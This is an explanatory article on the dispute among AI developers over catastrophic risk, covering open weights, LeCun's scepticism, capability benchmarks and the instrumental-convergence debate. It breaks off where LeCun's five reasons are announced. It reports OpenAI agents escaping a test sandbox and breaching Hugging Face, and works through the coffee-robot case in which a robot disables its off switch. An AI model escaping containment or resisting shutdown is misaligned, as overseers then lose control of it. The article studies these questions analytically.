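# The Dispute Among AI Developers over Catastrophic Risk: Meta, Open-Source Advocates and the Labs That Warn

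## The firms, the terms and the main dates

Since 2023, the people and companies that build artificial intelligence have disagreed publicly about whether it could cause a catastrophe. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "warning labs"), three of the most advanced developers, have warned that it could, with human extinction as the worst case, while continuing to build more powerful systems. The "risk sceptics" reject such claims or discount them heavily. The best known is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, when the dispute began. Meta itself and many advocates of open-source AI have also resisted the warnings, though not always for LeCun's reasons, and Meta's position has changed.

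Much of the dispute is about whether a developer should publish a powerful model for anyone to run. The terms used to describe that decision are ambiguous.

### Open, closed and partly open models

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

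With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and outsiders use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or change what it will do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a developer who releases a model loses this ability. "It's entirely out of your hands," NDTV quotes him as saying.

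An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the code and enough information about the training data for others to study, change and share the system. Open-weight models typically come without the training data or source code, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* explains. In everyday use, people call both "open source".

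Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, only to selected researchers and only for non-commercial use, as Kahn recounts in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (2023). Those terms meant it was not open source in the strict sense. It was not yet open-weight either, because only approved people could download it. Then the weights leaked online, and many people outside the approved group began to use them. The licence had not changed, but it gave Meta no way to retrieve the copies already in circulation. The safety dispute is mostly about what users can do with a model once they hold its weights, rather than what they are legally allowed to do.

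### What the parties mean by risk

People in this debate use "AI risk" to mean several things. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or a biological attack. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop or correct. Two other terms describe the size of the harm rather than how it comes about. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some people may fear an AI-assisted epidemic but consider warnings of extinction absurd.

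The parties often answer claims their opponents did not make. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta to ask whether it had released LLaMA irresponsibly. The fear, Kahn writes, was that people would misuse the model to spread misinformation, run scams or carry out cyberattacks. The following week LeCun rebutted a different scenario, in which developers stumble into superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field) and it escapes them before they notice. He called that "just preposterous", but even if he is entirely right, that does not answer the senators' question. Amodei's case for caution over powerful open-weight models also relies on the risk that people will use them for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and does not depend on a rogue superintelligence.

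In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This looks like loss of control on a small scale, but LeCun disagrees. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes.

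### The people and organisations

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with former colleagues in 2021. Two academics share their alarm. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, leads the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

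LeCun has since left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, so he no longer speaks for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, does. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he published an essay in favour of open-source AI in August 2026, alongside a new model for developers. Alexandr Wang leads the company's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that in October he presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model so far. Less than a month later, Meta launched a different model, Muse Ember, and charged developers for access through its own service. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* lists the prices.

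The open-source community is more loosely organised than a company. Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing models, Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that trains and publishes language models. All three signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to the European Union's leaders. The letter is about Europe's control over its own technology rather than superintelligence, the subject of LeCun's argument. The individual advocates of openness who come up repeatedly are Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to programmers.

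Firms that publish weights and firms that sell closed models appear on both sides of the dispute. In 2023 Emad Mostaque signed the best-known warning of extinction from AI as head of Stability AI, which made its name with openly released image models. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the same warning. Microsoft was also among the first 25 signers of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026 that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla signed it as well.

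OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three labs that warn of catastrophic risk, had not signed that letter in defence of open weights when it launched (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 27 July Anthropic was the only major developer that had not signed, according to Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*.

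The two camps' positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, Amodei replied the same day that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He has described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer cannot control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. Both camps accept that nobody can take published weights back, but they disagree about how much danger follows from that and what governments should do.

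The companies are also divided internally. On 28 July 2026, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies organised a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced work. Scott (2026) reports in an opinion piece, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, that it drew more than 1,300 signatures, and criticises both letters for leaving the power of the large companies in place.

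That complaint belongs to an older strand of criticism, from researchers who care most about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing. They also distrust talk of extinction, for reasons that have little to do with publishing weights. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the field doesn't split neatly into two camps, because people disagree over many separate questions. For example, a person's view on whether open models will pose a significant risk does not determine their view on whether AI companies profit from attention to existential risk.

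### How the dispute began

The first public fight over withholding a language model came in February 2019 and was about misuse. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. The company published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote, lists the risks as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing, and does not mention extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

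Many academics in the field were unimpressed, and some accused OpenAI of trying to generate hype. Howard took the question more seriously in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that another group could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. It would also shut out small organisations, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay to train its own. Publishing the model would bring malicious use sooner, though keeping it secret would leave the public with fewer defences and less understanding. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

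In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to publish the full GPT-2 model with what it called a staged release. It would publish larger versions at intervals and study the effects of each, while selected partners examined the biggest ones in private. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

By then, people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Yet OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The episode settled little, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse could mean that the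 caution had been needless, that it had worked, or that the model was too weak to be of much use to criminals.

The argument about extinction reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed it. There were more than 350 first signers, all executives, researchers or engineers, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

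The statement gives no route to extinction, no probability and no date, which helps explain why so many people could agree to it but also makes it hard to test. It shows that many prominent builders of AI were willing to endorse the concern publicly, but little more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

Two weeks later, at a Meta event in Paris, LeCun broke openly with his two fellow laureates. He suggested that Hinton and Bengio were perhaps guilty of a failure of imagination. He compared asking about the safety of superintelligent AI in 2023 to asking about the safety of the turbojet in 1930. Nobody had yet invented the turbojet, and careful engineering later made it very reliable. He thought that present language models would not lead to superintelligence, and that the companies asking for licences wanted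 to hold back open-source competitors.

He repeated that last charge in a post of 22 November 2026, which NDTV reproduces. He accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 in order to get open models banned and stay in control himself.

### Main dates

- February to November 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, then releases it in stages.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
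- 13 June 2023: LeCun calls the fear of a runaway superintelligence "preposterous".
- 25 July 2023: Amodei warns a US Senate subcommittee about the future of open models.
- November 2025: Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others urge the EU to back open-source AI.
- July 2026: OpenAI models escape a test environment and breach Hugging Face.
- 24 July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others publish a letter in defence of open-weight models.
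- 28 July 2026: Employees of leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg's essay for open-source AI appears with a new Meta model.
- October 2026: Meta unveils Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model.
- 9 November 2026: Meta launches Muse Ember and sells access to it through its own service.
- 22 November 2026: LeCun accuses Amodei of exaggerating danger to keep control of AI.

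## Are current systems too limited to be dangerous?

LeCun's main reason for dismissing talk of catastrophe is technical. He thinks language models lack abilities that even a cat has, and that making the models bigger won't supply them. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models have no model of the physical world and no persistent memory, and they cannot really reason or plan.
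2. A system would need those abilities to cause a catastrophe.
3. So the debate is premature until somebody builds a system that can learn about the world as well as a cat does.

Most of what LeCun says in public supports the first premise. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) summarises a January interview in which he told the Financial Times that language models are useful but a dead end on the way to superintelligence, because language constrains them and they don't understand the physical world. A separate complaint is that a language model works within a context window, a fixed amount of text it can take in at once, and learns nothing lasting from what it reads there, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. LeCun says much less to defend the second premise, which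 is the weaker of the two.

LeCun has varied in how strongly he makes this point. He told Wired that extending language models until they reach human-level intelligence is complete nonsense, according to Sofokleous10's *Μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να φτάσει την ανθρώπινη;* (2026), a Greek article on his new company. By June he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "it's kind of a slow way", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports from the VivaTech conference. The difference matters for safety because language models will never become the superintelligence that the warnings describe if they are a dead end, but they still could if they are only slow. In that case there is more time to prepare, and the important question is how much more.

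LeCun has a financial stake in the answer, since AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, to build an alternative to language models. That doesn't make him wrong, and the labs that warn of catastrophic risk have a large stake in the opposite answer.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

The alternative is a "world model", a system that learns how the world behaves and uses that knowledge to predict the results of its actions. LeCun's design for one is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he developed at Meta and published in 2022. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build such models.

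Suppose a video shows a hand pushing a glass off a table. A system that tries to generate the next few seconds of video must predict every pixel, including the path of each splinter, which nobody can do. A person watching predicts that the glass will fall and probably break, which is much simpler and more useful. JEPA is designed for this second kind of prediction. It learns abstract representations instead of predicting each pixel of an image, as Sofokleous10 explains.

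It does this with two components. An encoder, E, turns what the camera records into a list of numbers that describes the scene. A predictor, P, takes the description of the present scene and produces a description of a later one. If x is the scene now, y is the scene a moment later and a is the action taken in between, training adjusts both components so that

P(E(x), a) ≈ E(y).

Because the comparison is between two descriptions, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable and irrelevant. But an encoder that gave every scene the same description would make prediction perfect and useless, so designers have to design the training to prevent this.

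Once trained, such a system can plan by encoding the current scene, running many possible action sequences through the predictor, and scoring each by how close its predicted outcome comes to a goal. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process with the new scene. Storyboard18 describes a version called V-JEPA that learns from video and spatial data, and LeCun says such systems can plan, reason and keep a persistent memory.

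The contrast with language models is real but easy to overstate. Learning that glasses fall helps a model predict text about falling glasses, so a model trained on words can learn something about the world. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the claim that whatever language models learn about the world from words is too limited to support reasoning and planning. Researchers can test that claim by giving them reasoning and planning tasks.

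### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to expect failure. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the pieces before it. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. Then the chance that n steps all go right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The chance of success falls quickly as a task gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. If this calculation described language models correctly, they would almost never complete a long plan, whether useful or harmful.

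If the system notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 90%, even though the model is no more accurate at any single step. The argument therefore depends on assuming that mistakes are never corrected. The assumption that errors are independent matters less, since clustered errors would leave more runs with no errors at all.

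Repair doesn't eliminate the problem. At 10,000 steps the improved system is back to 37%, and some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. A system may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. But how often a real system catches its own mistakes has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the formula.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the most direct measurement. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and react to the results. METR then fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter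 length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is roughly 200 times the figure for GPT-4. If failures occur at a constant rate during a task, as in LeCun's formula, the rate of unrepaired failure per minute of work must have fallen about 200-fold in three years.

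Succeeding half the time is a low standard, however. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's measured values may differ from these calculations. METR's 80% horizon is also growing quickly, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it was doubling about every 4.2 months.

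Time horizons are becoming harder to measure for the most capable models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. A correction in March 2026 had already cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizons apply to self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, unlike most people's work, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that an agent can do any 12-hour job.

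### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, more directly tests LeCun's complaint that these systems can't learn as animals do. The player gets a series of small interactive games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent.

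In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) then reported two scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. The gap is relevant to LeCun's point about memory because it suggests that software around a model can make up for some of what the model doesn't retain. A game on a screen is still much simpler than a kitchen, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

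AI systems have improved as fast in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to stay difficult for a long time. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors reflect badly on the benchmark, but correcting them cannot explain most of the rise in scores.

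### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A benchmark only contains problems that its makers could already solve, but mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. The hypothesis concerns what is now called the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the problems for which the institute offered prizes in 2000.

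Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product of the attempt. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros out of a strip of fixed width instead of confining them to a line. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

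Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He called the new one "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Their statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the checks:

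- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, which guards against a proof of some easier statement under the same name.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the argument.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers had unnoticed bugs at once.

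So the result is much firmer than a company's claim, although nobody yet understands it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical prose. Alpöge first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the number was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still gave the larger figure on 4 December. By then the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

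Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI could not have done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the model over a period of months. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which is consistent with Marcus's account. Marcus has a good case that the proof doesn't show a machine doing research by itself, but it is now much harder to maintain that language models only repeat what people have already written.

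A human may also have been getting close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript attempting a different proof without AI, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

The proof is also a severe test of error accumulation. If each of its 17 million lines were an independent step, and only one error in a million steps escaped repair, the chance of a correct proof would be about 4 in 100 million. Lines of code aren't independent steps, and Alpöge suspects that most of them are unnecessary, but the conclusion holds even after large adjustments to the estimate. Long chains of reasoning can succeed when something reliable catches the errors. Here, Lean rejected faulty steps, which let the system try again.

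That explanation also gives the sceptics an opening, because very little outside mathematics and software comes with a checker like Lean.

### "Let's not talk about cats"

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied on 22 November, in a post that NDTV reproduces, that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that no car could yet drive itself anywhere a person could (level-5 autonomy), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

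People who replied to LeCun objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first objection has some force, since a learner driver already knows a great deal about moving objects and other people. But it doesn't fully answer LeCun, because 17 years is still far less than billions of hours. The second objection depends mostly on how self-driving is defined. A taxi service in selected cities is an achievement in the physical world, but it falls short of level 5.

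In Seoul on 12 October, before the Riemann proof appeared, LeCun said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The proof falls within his exception for mathematics, so it doesn't contradict his 2026 position.

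The sceptics' best reply is that success in mathematics and programming may be weak evidence of how AI will perform in laboratories, in factories or on battlefields. In mathematics and programming, a computer can easily mark millions of attempts, and the rules never change. Feedback in the other settings is slow and noisy, and mistakes can be serious or irreversible. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility of a world in which AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

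None of the measurements above refutes this, because METR's tasks, ARC's games and FrontierMath all take place inside a computer and have clear criteria for success. The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot reason or cannot carry out long sequences of steps. The remaining parts of the first premise are that the models learn inefficiently, retain little by themselves and have not shown general competence in the physical world.

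In Seoul LeCun also argued that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. Recent progress is less reassuring. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, noted that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Even if progress is gradual on average, it could still take everyone by surprise in the field where the danger lies.

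### Not human-level, but dangerous?

A system could be less intelligent than a human and still be dangerous, so LeCun's argument has to show more than a gap in intelligence. His comparisons with teenagers and cats are mostly about how efficiently a system learns, but danger depends on what it can do once it has learned. A program that needed a thousand lifetimes of practice to become good at breaking into computers would still be good at it, and anyone could copy it.

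LeCun exempts two fields from his criticism, and one of them is software, where cyberattacks happen. He told Wired, in remarks quoted by The News, that language models are "becoming really good at generating code". An attack on a hospital network or a power company doesn't require an understanding of how physical objects behave or the ability to drive a car. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without a body or the common sense of a cat. That incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, and whether a cyberattack could become one depends on how well essential systems can withstand it.

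A person who misuses a model can also supply what it lacks. Someone planning a biological attack already has hands, a memory and a goal, and might want only the missing knowledge and advice from the model. Lack of physical skill may still hold them back, so researchers have tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The results are far more relevant to the danger than the comparison with a cat. LeCun replied in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models, meaning train them further, so that they don't give dangerous answers. That safeguard is weak for an open-weight model because users can fine-tune it again.

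AI research is the hardest case for the view that current systems are too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could get there. If he is right, it hardly matters whether language models can reach human-level intelligence themselves, because they could help somebody find a method that can.

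Yudkowsky's analogy makes his inference sound stronger than it is. Some parts of AI research are easy to test, such as making a program run faster. Others give slow and ambiguous feedback, such as judging which idea deserves a year of work and a large share of the computers. Alpöge's months of guidance suggest that human judgement still mattered even in mathematics. Understanding AI says the proof may foreshadow faster progress but adds that "nobody knows for sure".

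LeCun's argument is strongest against the scenario he attacks most often, in which a machine takes over the world. To manage without people, a system would have to keep power stations, chip factories and supply lines running, and the ability to prove theorems does not show that it could. It might get people to do the physical work for a time by paying or deceiving them, but that would be slower and more fragile than the takeovers in science fiction.

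The limits of current systems are only a temporary reassurance, and LeCun is working to overcome them. The News quotes AMI Labs as aiming for controllable and safe systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan". Those quoted abilities are almost exactly what he says today's models lack. He doesn't expect to finish next year, and he told the VivaTech audience that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" by then. But if AMI Labs succeeds, nobody will be able to argue that its systems are harmless because they can't plan or understand the world, and the case for their safety will have to rest entirely on whether people can control them.

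## Does danger require self-awareness or malice?

Whether people can control a very capable machine depends partly on what it would try to do. Sceptics often reassure the public that AI has no self-awareness, no will of its own and no malice. Those words run together several properties that can occur separately:

- Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain.
- Self-awareness, in the sense that matters here, is having usable information about oneself and one's situation. A program that can act on the fact that its operators will delete it at five o'clock has some, whether or not it feels anything.
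- Goal-directed behaviour is choosing actions by whether they will bring about some result, as a chess program does.
- Malice is wanting somebody to suffer harm.

LeCun remarked in 2019 that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one. A virus also has no self-awareness or malice. Unlike a virus, a machine that escaped its operators' control would have to pursue some result and notice that people might stop it, but it could do both without feeling anything or wishing anyone ill. Consciousness may matter for how people ought to treat a machine, but a system that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it is conscious.

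The roboticist Rodney Brooks blames the worry about AI on people who overlook "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism*, in a catalogue of sceptical arguments sorted by the kind of mistake they think each contains. They are plainly not neutral, but Brooks's phrase does combine sentience and volition, which need separating. Nobody knows how to build a sentient machine, but developers already sell agents that pursue goals over many steps.

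### The argument from evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the fullest statement of the sceptical case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense does not determine what the goal is. Animals want to survive because they evolved that goal through natural selection. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people have come to conflate intelligence with the urge to dominate. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they argue that these systems had no need to develop a survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

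Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they allow that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. But they say the robots would remain under human command. Their argument is therefore about loss of control, and someone could accept all of it and still fear a catastrophe through misuse.

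Most people who fear loss of control would agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals. That is one reason they worry, since a highly intelligent system could pursue a goal that people would hate. Evolution gave animals a survival drive, but it doesn't follow that a machine that didn't evolve will lack one, because the drive could have other sources. A machine might work out that it has to keep running to finish some other job. A language model might also pick up self-preservation from the text it learns from, since that text was written by people, who did evolve.

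### The coffee robot

When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, relied on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If somebody nearby might switch the robot off and it can prevent this, Russell said, the best solution mathematically is always to do so.

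The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing to deliver it is worth 0. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can disable its switch, which costs 0.05 in time and effort. Its two options are then worth:

- leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- disable the switch: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch. Fear, hatred and the will to live do not appear anywhere in the calculation. (Russell's claim that the robot will always do this assumes that disabling the switch is free. Here it stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 0.2.)

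LeCun answered that designers would add a safeguard. If the objective penalises disabling the switch by more than 0.15, the value of that option falls below 0.80 and the robot leaves the switch alone. He said the behaviours that worried Russell were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". To him, warning about a robot without such terms was like warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

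In this example LeCun is right, and the question is whether designers can specify such penalties for every case. If the task is worth V, the chance of switch-off is q and disabling the switch costs c, the penalty has to exceed

qV − c.

A penalty of 0.2 is enough for one cup of coffee. If the same robot takes on a job worth 10, the penalty has to exceed 1.95, so the safeguard that worked for the small job fails. Designers could avoid that by making the penalty enormous or forbidding the action, but they would still have to define the action. A rule against touching the switch doesn't cover locking the door or persuading the owner to go out. Forbidding anything that makes a switch-off less likely would rule out too much, because doing the job quickly and well also makes it less likely.

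Zador instead objected that attacking people was a possible but strange solution, like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638. He expected humans to retaliate or build other robots for protection. In the sum above, retaliation adds a penalty for disabling the switch, and a large enough penalty does deter the robot. But this protection lasts only as long as people can retaliate effectively, which is in doubt with a superintelligence. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

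Russell's remedy is to leave machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. Suppose that the owner switches the robot off only when delivering the coffee would do harm worth −3, perhaps by scalding a child. This happens 20% of the time, and the robot cannot tell when. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.80, because the robot delivers good coffee in 80% of cases and does nothing in the others. Disabling it is now worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15. The robot has a reason to keep its switch working because the owner knows something it doesn't. If the robot becomes convinced that she only ever switches it off by mistake, that reason disappears, and disabling the switch is again worth 0.95, against 0.80 for leaving it alone. The remedy therefore depends on machines forming accurate beliefs about people without becoming overconfident, which is also hard to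 guarantee.

### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun said that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. He listed five reasons for confidence:

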